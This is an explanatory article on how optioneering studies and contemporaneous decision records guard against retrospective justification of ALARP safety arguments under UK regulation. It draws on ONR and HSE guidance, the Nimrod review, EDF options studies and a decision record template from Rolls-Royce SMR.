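# Optioneering and contemporaneous decision records as safeguards against retrospective justification

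## What is retrospective justification, and why are ALARP arguments open to it?

Retrospective justification means arguing, after making a choice, that the choice resulted from an analysis that did not guide it. Safety engineers worry about it because a company that wants to run a reactor, a chemical plant or a railway has to explain in writing why the operation is safe enough, and may write that explanation only after the design is complete or operation has begun.

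Engineers use two main practices to guard against retrospective justification. Optioneering means identifying, comparing and selecting design options in a structured way, and giving the reasons for each rejection. A decision record is a dated document stating a decision, the options considered, the reasons, the assumptions and who approved it. The record is contemporaneous if it was written when the decision was made, before the outcome was known.

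In the UK, optioneering and contemporaneous decision records both serve a legal duty to reduce risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The dutyholder (the organisation with this duty) can choose how to meet it, but is then expected to defend that choice. How easily it can construct the defence after choosing depends on how the ALARP test works.

### The duty and its two questions

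The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect their employees, and anyone else their work may harm, "so far as is reasonably practicable" (SFAIRP). Engineers usually say ALARP instead. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's general workplace safety regulator, treats the two terms as interchangeable except in formal legal drafting (*ALARP "at a glance"*). Both involve weighing a risk against the money, time and trouble needed to control it.

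The ALARP test is deliberately weighted towards safety. A dutyholder must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes, so a measure can be compulsory even if it costs more than its benefits are worth. In HSE's two extreme examples, spending £1m to spare five workers bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, but spending £1m to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously not.

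In *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, its October 2025 guide for inspectors, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Great Britain's nuclear safety regulator, reduces the ALARP test to two questions: "What more could be done to reduce the risk?" and "Why shouldn't this be done?" HSE used to put a similar pair to operators of major chemical sites, but in *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a circular it has since withdrawn, the second question was "Why have I not done it?" A designer can answer ONR's second question before making any choices. HSE's wording was natural for plants already in operation, but it assumes the measure is missing, so anyone who answers it is explaining a past choice.

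Usually nobody needs to do the weighing from scratch, because regulators recognise relevant good practice, which are established controls that they accept as normally meeting the ALARP duty in similar circumstances. The sources range from Approved Codes of Practice, which have special legal status, to unwritten industry practice. No statute mentions the concept, and a dutyholder may do something else if it can show that this meets the duty. But ONR tells its inspectors that dutyholders should not use a cost-benefit analysis to reject good practice unless the alternative is demonstrably equivalent or better.

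This makes a weak design harder to defend after the fact, because the dutyholder does not control the standard and its engineers have to justify departing from a published code. Where the technology is new, there may be no applicable code. ONR then treats whatever good practice exists as a starting point for a more detailed argument. The dutyholder writes that argument itself, so it has more room to invent a justification when the hazards are unfamiliar.

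An ALARP argument usually appears in a safety case, which is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Every nuclear site licence has conditions that require safety cases. One of these conditions, as reproduced in 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026), defines a safety case as "documentation to justify safety" from design through to decommissioning. No law explicitly requires a separate document proving ALARP, but ONR expects a nuclear dutyholder to demonstrate ALARP in its safety case.

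Safety cases have drifted from their purpose, and the regulator, ONR, agrees. A 2025 government review described them as increasingly long, technical and complex. In *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), ONR announced shorter guidance, meant to help operators return to documents they use rather than ones "produced primarily to satisfy regulatory process". A company that writes its safety case mainly for the regulator has little reason to write it until the regulator needs it.

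### What the court said about timing

The test of gross disproportion comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1949. A stretch of underground roadway had given way and killed a miner, and his widow sued. The Coal Mines Act 1911 put an absolute duty on mine owners to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. An owner could escape liability only by proving that it was not reasonably practicable to avoid or prevent the breach, as CASCAIDr's 2017 note on the case explains.

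The Board argued that shoring up all the roads in all its mines would be prohibitively expensive. The court considered the much smaller cost of securing the stretch that fell, which already had timber supports along half its length. That cost was not great compared with the risk to life, and the Board lost. According to an encyclopedia entry on *Edwards v National Coal Board*, the Board had never weighed the cost of the precaution against the risk. If so, its argument about the whole country's mines looks like one put together for the litigation, which would make the leading case on reasonable practicability an example of retrospective justification.

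Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" is a narrower term than "physically possible". It implies a computation that weighs the amount of risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, and the defendant discharges its burden by showing a gross disproportion between the two. He added that the computation "falls to be made by the owner" and "at a point of time anterior to the accident". Bampton (2025) gives the same wording in slides on ALARP for an occupational hygiene audience. HSE's guide ends its quotation of the passage one sentence earlier and so omits the point about timing.

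Asquith's sentence sets the accident as the cutoff, but a justification is retrospective if it comes after the choice of design. An owner who completes a design, then does the computation, then opens the plant has still done it before any accident. The sentence therefore counts against a computation first made for the courtroom, but not against one first made for the licensing file. It may not even require the owner to have written anything down. Another possible reading is that it only settles which knowledge counts, namely what the owner could have known before the accident, and on that reading the cutoff is still the accident.

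### How much room the test leaves

A dutyholder answers the first question, what more could be done, by listing possible measures, so the answer depends on how complete the list is. In *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, another withdrawn circular, HSE's directorate for hazardous installations considered risks ALARP if neither its inspectors nor the operator could identify further measures that looked reasonable on their face. Inspectors could add to the list, which is a safeguard, but the designers are usually best placed to notice a missing option, and by then they have a design to defend.

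Gross disproportion also has no fixed size. HSE acknowledges in its principles for cost benefit analysis that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on it and that HSE has no formula. The figures in common use come from John Locke, a former Director General of HSE, who spoke at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. He suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers and, for risks to the public, about 2 where the risk is low and around 10 where it is high. These are rules of thumb, and HSE has not applied them uniformly. Its chemical-sites circular mentioned 10 as a suggested upper value, but for hazardous installations HSE wanted "at least 10" at the boundary of unacceptable risk.

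Estimates of benefit can change the result more than the choice of disproportion factor does. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views that carries a pipeline operators' association's reference, gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people, seriously injure 40 and slightly injure 200. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant has 25 years left to run. At the money values then in use (£1.25m for a death, £140,000 for a serious injury and £11,000 for a slight one), eliminating the risk is worth about £8,200. With a factor of 10, the company might have to spend up to about £82,000.

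If the true chance is instead 1 in 10,000, the benefit becomes £82,000 and the spending limit £820,000. HSE reckoned that the uncertainty in accident frequencies may be an order of magnitude or more, so an analyst could defend either figure in good conscience. Regulators know this and want sensitivity analysis, and neither HSE nor ONR accepts an ALARP argument that rests on cost-benefit analysis alone. Those checks can show that a result depends heavily on uncertain assumptions, but they are much less effective at revealing that the analyst knew which answer the project needed.

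Much of this guidance is changing. HSE is reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors, which date from 2001. In its response to the *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2026), the UK Government promises to set up an expert panel on the tolerability of risk and to clarify how proportionality applies to nuclear sites under the 1974 Act. In *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026), ONR said it expected the final version of its revised Safety Assessment Principles, which guide its inspectors' judgements, in December 2026. The two questions and the gross disproportion test are in ONR's October 2025 guide.

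### What waiting does to the answer

Even if the options are listed honestly and the numbers are perfect, the ALARP test gives different results at different times, because the cost of changing a design rises as the design matures. In an invented example, a measure has a safety benefit worth £3m. At the concept stage it would cost £6m, twice the benefit. After the design freeze, when any change has to go through formal change control, it would cost £60m, 20 times the benefit. With a disproportion factor of 10, the dutyholder must spend up to £30m, so the law requires the measure at the concept stage but not after the design freeze.

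| Disproportion factor | Most the dutyholder must spend | Measure at concept stage (£6m) | Measure after design freeze (£60m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (low risk to the public) | £6m | On the line | Excused |
| 3 (upper figure for workers) | £9m | Required | Excused |
| 10 (high risk to the public) | £30m | Required | Excused |

The hazard and the benefit are the same in both columns. The cost has risen to £60m because £54m of it is for undoing the dutyholder's own work. An inspector who checks every figure in the late argument will find no error. A company that never looked at the measure gets the same excuse as one that could not have known about it, and it also saves £6m. The tenfold rise is invented, but it is uncontroversial that costs rise as a project proceeds. The Office of Rail and Road, the rail regulator, warns in *Health and safety by design* that controls which were reasonably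 practicable in the initial design become significantly more expensive later.

The guide from ONR, the nuclear regulator, does not say whether a dutyholder may count costs that its own delay created. ONR allows "any costs borne by the dutyholder" in implementing a measure, including lost profit. It warns against inflated figures, such as charging the cost of a whole outage to a safety measure that only lengthens the outage. HSE's views in the UKOPA draft are stricter in places. Costs must be necessary for the measure, with no gold plating. If a company refuses a measure largely because of lost production, it should show that doing the work during planned downtime would not change the balance. This last rule comes closest to addressing delay, since it stops a company from basing its case on an expensive time to do the work, but it does not cover costs that are higher because the company considered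 the measure late.

Railway guidance covers this situation. In its *Strategy for regulation of health and safety risks* (2017), ORR quotes the Rail Safety and Standards Board, the industry's standards body, which says a company may not argue that a safety measure costs too much if it could and should have identified the measure earlier in the project, when it would have had to adopt it. Under that rule, the £60m in the example is no defence. The rule is guidance, not statute, though ORR later withdrew its own cost-benefit guidance because people taking safety decisions already made good use of the Board's.

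There is still a decent case for counting late costs. The £60m could be spent elsewhere, whoever is to blame for it, and might prevent far more than £3m worth of harm there. HSE accepts that bringing older plant up to modern standards may not be reasonably practicable, although a partial upgrade may be, and it would be odd to hold a company responsible for not using a technique that nobody had invented when it built the plant. The rail rule deals with this through the words "could and should". But applying those words requires evidence of what the designers knew and which measures they considered at the concept stage. If they wrote nothing down at the time, the main evidence is their own memory, and they have an interest in the outcome.

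### The warnings, and the Nimrod

Regulators have warned about this problem for two decades. HSE's Research Report 151, *Good practice and pitfalls in risk assessment* (2003), lists among its pitfalls the use of a risk assessment to justify a decision already made. In 2017, ORR named the same use of options studies as one of the obstacles to designing out risk, and called for "a more honest and open approach". In September 2025, it was still asking companies not to use cost-benefit analysis and optioneering in this way. The repeated warnings suggest that the practice is not rare, though none of these documents measures how common it is.

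The date of an argument has no bearing on whether it is true, and the ALARP duty is about risk, so a design picked on a hunch can satisfy it. But a reader sees only the argument for the chosen design. If the company had picked a different design, it would probably have produced an equally confident document for that one, so the reader learns very little from the document's existence. And if a late analysis does find a better option, the company faces the £60m price for it.

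A fatal aircraft accident showed how dangerous this can be. The Royal Air Force had flown the Nimrod, a maritime patrol aircraft, since 1969. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over southern Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all fourteen people on board died. The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009.

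BAE Systems prepared XV230's safety case between 2001 and 2005 for the Ministry of Defence team that managed the aircraft, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. By then the Nimrod had flown for about thirty years, and Haddon-Cave found that the people involved widely assumed it was safe anyway. Because the conclusion was already settled, the work became a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and the safety case was still accepted.

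The Nimrod safety case missed a fire risk that had been in the aircraft for decades. A duct carrying very hot air from the engines ran through a bay close to fuel pipes, and a later modification for air-to-air refuelling gave fuel another way to reach it. Haddon-Cave concluded that escaped fuel had most probably ignited on that duct. In his judgement, a careful safety case would have identified the danger, and the crew would not have died. The duct was already in place by 2001, so this differs from the invented example, where delay made a known measure too expensive. The Nimrod team could still have found the hazard and dealt with it, but they were looking for confirmation that the aircraft was safe and were not troubled by the many unfinished entries in the hazard log.

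Some retrospective justification is dishonest, in that the author knows the analysis came after the choice but presents it as the reason for it. Much of it is probably sincere. Engineers who believe in their design look for reasons when asked, find some that are true, and come to remember them as the reasons they chose it. The Nimrod case seems to have involved elements of both. The belief that the aircraft was safe appears to have been genuine, but Haddon-Cave also criticised BAE Systems for giving its customer a misleading impression of how complete the work was. Penalties for false statements may deter dishonest authors, but they have no effect on those who believe what they wrote.

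## How does an optioneering study work?

ONR sets out a nine-step process for optioneering studies in an appendix to its ALARP guide. It calls the process indicative, so dutyholders may work differently, but inspectors may treat it as relevant good practice. ONR considers optioneering most important where risks are novel or complex, where no relevant good practice applies, and throughout the design stages of major projects.

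### The nine steps

ONR presents the steps as a flow chart, with little detail on how to carry them out, so an invented example can help explain them. In this example, a company is designing a building to store containers of radioactive waste. The waste gives off heat, and the containers may leak if they get too hot.

1. Define the problem. The team writes down what the design has to achieve, which here is to keep the containers below a stated temperature.
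2. Identify the stakeholders. These include the people who will operate and maintain the store, the regulators, and the managers who will make the decision.
3. Establish the study team. ONR wants several disciplines to contribute, so the company might pick a ventilation engineer, a safety analyst and someone who has run a similar store.
4. Identify requirements and constraints, such as legal dose limits, security rules and the size of the site.
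5. Identify options, using established standards and experience from elsewhere. The team finds three. In option A, warm air rises through a tall stack and draws cool air in behind it, with no machinery. Option B has two independent sets of fans. Option C has one set of fans, and operators bring in portable ones if it fails.
6. Select the factors for comparing the options. ONR's chart groups them into health and safety, environmental and other factors. This team uses safety, cost and schedule.
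7. Evaluate the options against those factors.
8. Produce a study report.
9. Record the stakeholders' decision and their rationale. They may select one or more options or reject them all, in which case the team revisits the requirements and constraints.

The study report and the decision are separate steps because the team writes the report and the stakeholders make the decision. If the managers choose something the team did not recommend, a reader can see this and look for their reasons. On a major project, ONR expects the company to repeat the process as the design matures.

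### Starting from the safest option

ONR tells its inspectors to look for optioneering that begins with the safest option. In the example, the team starts with the stack and needs a reason to give it up. If it started with the single set of fans, it would need a reason to pay for anything better. The starting point matters only because the figures are uncertain. Doubtful points tend to be decided against the option that has to be justified, and under ONR's order that is the less safe design.

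Australia's offshore petroleum safety regulator, NOPSEMA, takes a similar approach. Under its *ALARP Guidance Note* (2022), a safety case should show that the operator chose the lowest-risk option, or explain why a higher-risk one is ALARP. NOPSEMA also rejects "reverse ALARP" arguments, in which an operator tries to justify removing protection by arguing that the savings outweigh the added risk.

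The safest option is not always obvious. ONR wants dutyholders to consider the whole life of a facility and everyone at risk, and it points out that a safety measure can create new dangers, for example by activating when it shouldn't. A tall stack might be the safest way to cool the store but the most dangerous to build and demolish. ONR generally prefers eliminating a hazard to reducing it, and reducing it to controlling it. It also prefers robust engineering to procedures, which counts against option C, where operators have to fetch portable fans.

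The dutyholder should document every option it considered, including partial options and combinations. A shorter stack might keep the containers cool for several days without power, and the company could combine it with one set of fans. If the team doesn't list that option, it can reject the tall stack as too expensive and choose option C without considering the shorter one. ONR also asks dutyholders to consider how long each option takes to put in place, since a quick, simple measure can reduce the risk while they work on a fuller one.

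A study can document every option without analysing all of them in depth. One sentence would be enough to reject seawater cooling for a store 50 miles inland, for example. ONR expects the depth of analysis to match the level of risk, with more rigour where relevant good practice is lacking or the design falls short of it. The Ministry of Defence's *SMP07. Risk and ALARP Evaluation* (2021), a procedure for military equipment projects, allows a brief entry where the case for accepting or rejecting a measure is clear, and calls for more detail where there are several real alternatives. The UK government's *Ways of Working* (2025), a set of principles drawn up with the nuclear industry and its regulators, accepts judgement and order-of-magnitude estimates in place of detailed analysis.

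### Scores and weights

Teams often evaluate options by weighted scoring, especially when some factors are hard to express in money. They weight each factor by importance and score every option against every factor. For each option, they multiply each score by the factor's weight and add up the results. In the example, a high score for cost or schedule means the option is cheap or quick.

| Option | Safety | Cost | Schedule | Total with weights 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | Total with weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 |
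|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (stack) | 9 | 4 | 4 | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| B (two sets of fans) | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6.7 | 6.4 |
| C (one set of fans) | 5 | 9 | 9 | 6.2 | 7.4 |

With the first set of weights, option A gets 0.7 × 9 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.1 × 4 = 7.5 and wins. With the second set, C wins easily. The designs and scores are the same in both cases, and only the team's view of how much safety matters has changed.

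Each option here has the same score for cost as for schedule, so the result depends entirely on the weight for safety. A wins if that weight is above 5/9, or about 0.56, and C wins if it is below. B never wins. It comes closest at the crossover, where it scores about 6.6 and A and C both score about 6.8. A general weakness of adding up weighted scores is that a compromise can lose to one extreme or the other at every possible weighting, even if many engineers would choose it.

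### Why the highest total does not settle ALARP

The Ministry of Defence procedure describes weighted scoring and states that the highest-scoring option "will be the preferred solution", though it treats the technique as guidance and tells teams to consider other relevant factors. ONR also includes weighted criteria in its description of a good process, but it expects the chosen option to be the safest one that is reasonably practicable. A company may reject a safer option only if the extra cost is grossly disproportionate to the extra risk it removes. A weighted total cannot show this, because it lets a cheap design make up for lost safety at whatever rate the weights set.

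Suppose option C costs £10m, B £13m and A £21m, including the cost of any delay. Over the life of the store, B prevents £2m more harm than C, and A prevents £4m more than C.

If the risk to the public is high and the company uses a disproportion factor of 10, the extra £2m of benefit from choosing A over B justifies spending up to £20m more. A costs only £8m more, so the company must build A. If the risk is low and the factor is 2, the limit is £4m and the company may reject A. A also fails against C, since it costs £11m more and the limit is £8m. But B costs £3m more than C, and its extra £2m of benefit justifies up to £4m, so the company must build B, even though B cannot win on any weights. C fails the test in both cases, although it won with 7.4 under the second set of weights.

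Scoring is still useful for narrowing a long list and showing where team members disagree. But before choosing, the team has to go back to the actual costs and risks of the leading options, because a higher score does not justify rejecting a safer design.

The legal test may change. The law firm Burges Salmon argued for replacing gross disproportion with a broader test of what is proportionate, and its *A proportionate approach to health and safety risk* reports that the government's 2025 review of nuclear regulation recommended essentially the same thing. According to NEI Magazine's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*, the Treasury says the government is taking forward all the review's recommendations and expects to complete the reforms by the end of 2027. A proportionality test would probably favour safety less than the current test does, so its result would be closer to that of a weighted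 total, though the company would still have to defend its weights.

### Options studies at four nuclear stations

*ALARPing risk reduction measures* (Davy, Turner and Craig, 2019) describes options studies at four nuclear power stations that EDF Energy operates. Davy and Craig worked for Wood, an engineering consultancy, and Turner for EDF. The studies covered spills of fuel oil and water-treatment chemicals, mainly into the sea, not reactor accidents. The stations had been running for decades, so the teams looked for improvements to existing plant and could not choose between new designs.

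At each station, the team compared the equipment with current codes and standards to produce an initial list of improvements. A workshop then screened the options using rough costs. For each option, the team calculated the most EDF could justify spending. For each severity of spill, it multiplied the reduction in yearly frequency by the monetary value of preventing the spill, the years the station had left and a disproportion factor, and then added up the results. Options with a rough cost below 150% of that limit went forward, which left room for errors in the early estimates.

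| Station | Options listed | Taken forward | Proposed | Cost of proposed measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 12 | 2 | £130,000 |
| 2 | 56 | 10 | 4 | £60,000 |
| 3 | 33 | 4 | 1 | £70,000 |
| 4 | 48 | 6 | 2 | £85,000 |

For Station 3, Davy and colleagues give 33 options in their account of the workshop but 27 in their summary. The difference may be a slip, but a reader cannot tell whether the team merged six options, dropped them or miscounted. This is a small example of why ONR wants a full list.

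Station 2 shows why combinations of options matter. Its team considered two ways to stop leaks from a stretch of pipe carrying hydrazine, a chemical that limits corrosion. Double-walled pipe would cost £25,000 and on its own justified spending up to £389,000. Containment around the pipe would cost £10,000 and on its own justified spending up to £428,000. With either one in place, the other was worth less than £5,000, so a team that assessed them separately would have recommended both, even though the second would have cost more than it was worth.

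The order of assessment also affected the result. A dedicated delivery vehicle would cost £50,000, which was at first within its limit of £61,000. The team then selected two better measures. These did nothing about the spills that the vehicle would prevent, but they lowered the station's total risk and therefore the disproportion factor. This reduced the limit for the vehicle to £41,000, and the team rejected the vehicle. If the team had considered it first, they would have found the cost justified. Assessing the best measures first is sensible, but someone who wanted to avoid a particular measure could get it rejected in the same way by leaving it until last.

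At Station 1, the team followed HSE guidance that a company should adopt the option or combination of options with the lowest remaining risk, unless the cost is grossly disproportionate. For the sodium hypochlorite system, it recommended the measure that reduced risk the most without grossly disproportionate cost, even though another option had a better ratio of benefit to cost.

Before the study began, Station 4 already favoured a large separator at its outfall, which would catch oil before it reached the sea. The station had considered it earlier for other reasons. The team examined three versions. The cheapest cost £750,000, but EDF could justify spending at most about £410,000 to bring all the spill risk down to a broadly acceptable level. The team rejected all three and proposed two smaller measures that would bring £265,000 of benefit for £85,000. So a study can overturn a favourite,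 but rejecting this one saved EDF a lot of money. Station 1 is better evidence that the process can push a company towards safety, since the team there passed over better-value options.

The money value of a spill was one of the most uncertain figures. The teams used £1m, £10m and £100m for three levels of severity, and also tried half and five times those values. Davy and colleagues found that this rarely changed the results much. At Station 3, for example, the higher values brought four more options into consideration, but the team still needed only one measure.

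Station 4 looks more sensitive. Multiplying the values by five would raise the £410,000 limit to about £2.05m, which is more than the £1.52m cost of the most effective separator scheme, so that scheme would now pass when compared with doing nothing. It would still fail when compared with the £85,000 package, because it would cost about £1.4m more and add only about £725,000 of benefit. A study report therefore needs to state which baseline the team used.

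### How a team can build a study around its choice

A team that has already picked its design can still go through all nine steps and produce a convincing report. It can steer the result at almost every step, and early steering is harder to detect than late steering because it leaves less for a reader to check.

The easiest way to steer an optioneering study toward a decision already made is to define the problem narrowly. If the company has already decided to cool its store with fans, it can define the problem as which fans to buy. The team may then compare six models honestly and never consider a ventilation stack. To guard against this, the company can state the problem as a function, such as keeping the containers cool, and ask someone outside the project to approve the wording before anyone lists options.

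It also helps to check how the company made the earlier decisions that a study relies on. *Ways of Working* asks regulators and companies to respect an earlier narrowing of the options if it followed appropriate optioneering and circumstances have not changed. This is reasonable, because no project would finish if every meeting could reopen the basic concept. But the earlier study has to exist, and Stephens and Round (2017) warn in *Integrating ALARP and Inherent Safety into Fast-Track Design* that many engineering projects may have no evidence that the designers selected the safest reasonably practicable option.

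Constraints can remove an option before the scoring starts. A height limit of 15 metres, for example, would rule out the tall stack. That is reasonable if the limit comes from planning law, but if it reflects the architect's taste, it should be one of the factors, where it can count against the stack without eliminating it. The team should record who imposed each constraint and check it with them.

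Some constraints turn out to be guesses. One dutyholder told the UK Government's 2025 review that it had passed up modular manufacturing, which could have saved substantial time and money, partly because it thought the regulator would not like it, but the regulator told the review that nobody had asked. Budget caps need particular care. ONR ignores a dutyholder's ability to pay when it judges ALARP, and the Ministry of Defence does not let projects use their budget limits to justify a risk. A team that lists a budget cap as a requirement gets around both rules, because the cap excludes the safer option before anyone has to argue that the option is unaffordable.

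A team can pad out the list with weak options, such as cooling by liquid nitrogen, which nobody would build, or a stack twice as tall and expensive as it needs to be. The preferred design then beats several alternatives that never had a chance. Independent members can counter this if they have the authority to add options and improve the ones already listed, and if they can disagree with the chief engineer. *Ways of Working* warns against letting "a single strong voice" dominate. Because ONR asks for partial options, an inspector can ask why nobody tried a shorter stack. NOPSEMA wants operators to discuss the merits of different options and not simply "sell" the chosen design.

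The team can also adjust the weights after scoring. A manager who wants option C sees A ahead by 7.5 to 6.2 and suggests giving schedule more weight. The manager may be right, but the timing makes it impossible to tell. The Ministry of Defence warns of a similar temptation with its criteria for tolerable risk, where a team whose project fails the criteria may first try to change them. The remedy is to fix the weights and give reasons for them before anyone scores the options.

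Experienced engineers can often guess how the scores will come out, so fixing the weights first is not enough. A sensitivity test on the weights helps. If the report states that C wins only when safety has a weight below about 0.56, anyone who wants C has to openly defend a weight in that range. The test should cover the scores too. Under the first set of weights, raising C's safety score from 5 to 7 lifts its total to 7.6, just enough to beat A. The people who score safety should therefore not be responsible for delivering the project on time.

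ONR's *Design Safety Assurance* (2023), a guide for inspectors, describes optioneering as a common project management technique that often concentrates on cost, functionality and schedule without focusing on safety. A study done this way can be honest and thorough but still useless as evidence for ALARP, because safety had no influence on the result. When the company later needs an ALARP argument, it may be tempted to add a safety column to the old table. The date and the comparison would be genuine, but the safety reasoning would still be retrospective.

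More detail does not necessarily improve a study. In the same guide, ONR warns that "microscopic level optioneering can be harmful", because it may not produce the best overall solution for a practical amount of effort. Separate studies could find the best fan, filter and duct for the store, even though a stack would have made the fans unnecessary. ONR also doubts the value of justifying separate parts of a design against the ALARP test, since the overall risk is what matters. A long study is also hard to review. The 2025 review found that people reading overcomplicated safety cases lost sight of the overall case in the detail, and that a consultancy industry thrives on the complexity. An inspector with 50 pages on the choice of fan may not notice that the company never considered doing without fans. ONR advises doing the optioneering early and then keeping it under control during detailed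 design, so that the team does not have to argue over every small step.

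## What goes into a decision record, and what shows when it was written?

Some safeguards against a rigged options study, such as fixing the weights before anyone scores the options, work only if an outsider can later check what the team wrote and when. Rolls-Royce SMR's *Environment, Safety, Security and Safeguards Case Version 2, Tier 1, Chapter 27* (2024) outlines the company's decision record template, TS DD 02. The company is designing a small modular reactor, which is going through Generic Design Assessment (GDA), the UK regulators' staged review of a reactor design before they license a site.

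### The Rolls-Royce SMR template

Chapter 27 is about best available techniques, roughly the environmental counterpart of ALARP, but Rolls-Royce SMR uses the same template for all its design decisions.

In the first part of the record, the engineer describes the context of the decision, its scope and boundaries, the function the equipment has to perform, and the constraints and assumptions. Each assumption has a reference to the company's requirements database, which should help people find it if it turns out to be wrong.

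The engineer also gives the decision a level from 1 to 5. Level 1 is a major design decision that senior management must sign, and level 5 is one with minimal impact that an engineer can sign. This saves managers' time, but a team could keep an awkward choice from them by rating its impact too low or splitting it into several small decisions.

An assessment of complexity and impact then determines how much analysis the decision needs, whom the team must consult and when. Rolls-Royce SMR's *E3S Case Chapter 24* (2023) describes three depths of analysis: a simple comparison of advantages and disadvantages, red-amber-green ratings, and a scoring matrix for the most significant and complex decisions. Stakeholders sign the completed record if they take part in a formal technical review; otherwise, the meeting minutes list their names.

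Next, the decision gets a unique number. Rolls-Royce SMR treats this as an administrative step, but it comes before the team generates any options. If the numbers run in sequence, a gap would reveal a study that somebody started and dropped.

The team then reviews relevant good practice and experience from other plants, and lists possible ways to perform the function. It eliminates options that are not viable or are clearly inferior, describes the others in detail and notes any uncertainties in the data. If the list is still long, the team shortens it with a coarse screening. It could easily drop a safer option at these early stages, so the reason for each exclusion matters as much as the final comparison.

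In the evaluation, the team lists the strengths and limitations of each remaining option and identifies what distinguishes the options. Rolls-Royce SMR uses 20 criteria, covering business matters as well as safety, security and the environment. Its chief engineer and other senior staff agreed the weights for the whole project, so a team cannot adjust them to suit one decision, but it can still adjust the scores.

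The last part contains the conclusion, the reasons for it and any further work, including tests of the assumptions behind the choice. Staff also enter the decision in a register, noting its number, level, outcome, options, rationale, owner and status, and whether it concerns nuclear safety.

A register helps people find decisions, but its summaries are too short to judge them by. For example, Rolls-Royce SMR considered designs with two, three and four coolant loops, the circuits that carry heat away from the reactor. According to its public summary, it chose three to minimise the footprint of the reactor buildings. Anyone who wants to know whether the options differed in safety would have to read the full record.

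The further work can be substantial. Most pressurised water reactors have boric acid in their coolant to help control the nuclear reaction, but Rolls-Royce SMR chose to do without it. This eliminates faults in which the boron becomes too dilute, and it simplifies waste treatment. In 2023, the company still needed evidence on smaller control rod drives, greater demand for cooling and the compatibility of new materials, and it promised "further justification" in a later version. Such gaps are normal in an early design, but the paperwork would look much the same if the company had already settled the matter and intended to find the justification later. To distinguish the two cases, a reader needs to know whether a bad result could still have changed the choice.

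Completed records become evidence for the safety case. Rolls-Royce SMR's environmental team starts with claims, such as that the design minimises radioactive discharges, and uses the records to support them. It also works with the design engineers to make sure the records are detailed enough. This probably makes the records better, but the engineers also learn which conclusion the records have to support. The Environment Agency has since found, in ONR's *Demonstration of Best Available Techniques (BAT) for the Rolls-Royce SMR design* (2026), that the company presented some claims and evidence as complete while work was still going on.

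### An invented example

A record can be short. This one is for the waste store from the earlier example, now with a fourth option. It broadly follows the Rolls-Royce SMR template but adds entries for existing commitments and dissent.

| Section | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and level | DR-0147, level 1 |
| Dates | Opened 3 March 2026. Option list closed 17 March. Signed 9 April. |
| Context | The store must keep waste containers below 80°C for 60 years, including during power cuts. |
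| Boundaries | Cooling method only. We will choose fan models later. |
| Commitments so far | None. We have not fixed the height of the building or ordered any equipment. |
| Assumptions | The risk to the public is low, so we use a disproportion factor of 2. The tall stack costs £21m. |
| Consulted | Ventilation, safety, operations and planning staff |
| Good practice | We visited two similar stores. One has a stack and the other has fans. |
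| Options | A: tall stack, £21m. B: two sets of fans, £13m. C: one set of fans, £10m. D: short stack and one set of fans, £16m. |
| Screened out | Seawater cooling, because the site is 50 miles inland. |
| Evaluation | Compared with C, B prevents £2m more harm, D £2.5m and A £4m. B costs £3m more than C, within the limit of £4m. D costs £3m more than B, but the limit is £1m. A costs £8m more than B, but the limit is £4m. |
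| Uncertainty | We have little data on how often both sets of fans fail together. |
| Decision | B |
| Dissent | The operations manager prefers A: "We will not keep up the maintenance on two sets of fans for 60 years." The director accepts the concern but considers the maintenance budget adequate. |
| Further work | Get failure data from other operators by 1 September, before we order fans. |
| Reopen if | The price of A falls to £17m or less, A turns out to prevent at least £4m more harm than B, or the risk to the public is no longer low. |
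| Signed | Engineering director |

### The software version

Software developers keep a simpler record, called an architecture decision record. The programmer Michael Nygard proposed the format in Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011). arc42, which publishes a template for software documentation, lists the record's five parts: a numbered title, the context, the decision, its status and its consequences, including the bad ones. *Architecture Decision Record* recommends keeping the record to about a page.

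None of the five parts is specifically for rejected options, so an author can discuss them under context or leave them out. arc42's *Architecture Decisions* reproduces a sample record of a team's decision to keep such records. The sample has a date and a status but no alternatives, and its entry for consequences contains only a reference to Nygard's article. Such a record may be fine for a choice that developers can quickly reverse, but it would be no use in an ALARP argument, which depends on why the company rejected the safer options.

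One advantage of the short format is that busy people may actually use it. According to an experience report from Agile Alliance, few software teams write down their decisions, partly because they find architecture documentation too heavyweight. Engineers may likewise put off filling in a long form until well after the decision. Matching the depth of the record to the level of the decision should therefore make records more timely as well as less costly.

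### Kelly on lost reasons

The reasons for a decision can also disappear if nobody writes them down. Tim Kelly, a lecturer in critical systems engineering at the University of York, calls this "lost safety rationale" in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (2003). He writes that the safety reasons for a design are "best recorded at 'design-time'". If engineers write the safety argument only after the system has been designed and built, "it is possible to lose" some of the safety reasoning behind their choices, which may weaken the final safety case.

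Kelly is worried that good reasons will go missing, leaving a sound design with a weaker safety case than it deserves. This is a modest claim and not quite about retrospective justification, but once the original reasons are gone, whoever writes the safety case has to replace them. An engineer trying to remember a five-year-old decision may mix memory with invention, and neither the engineer nor the reader can tell them apart.

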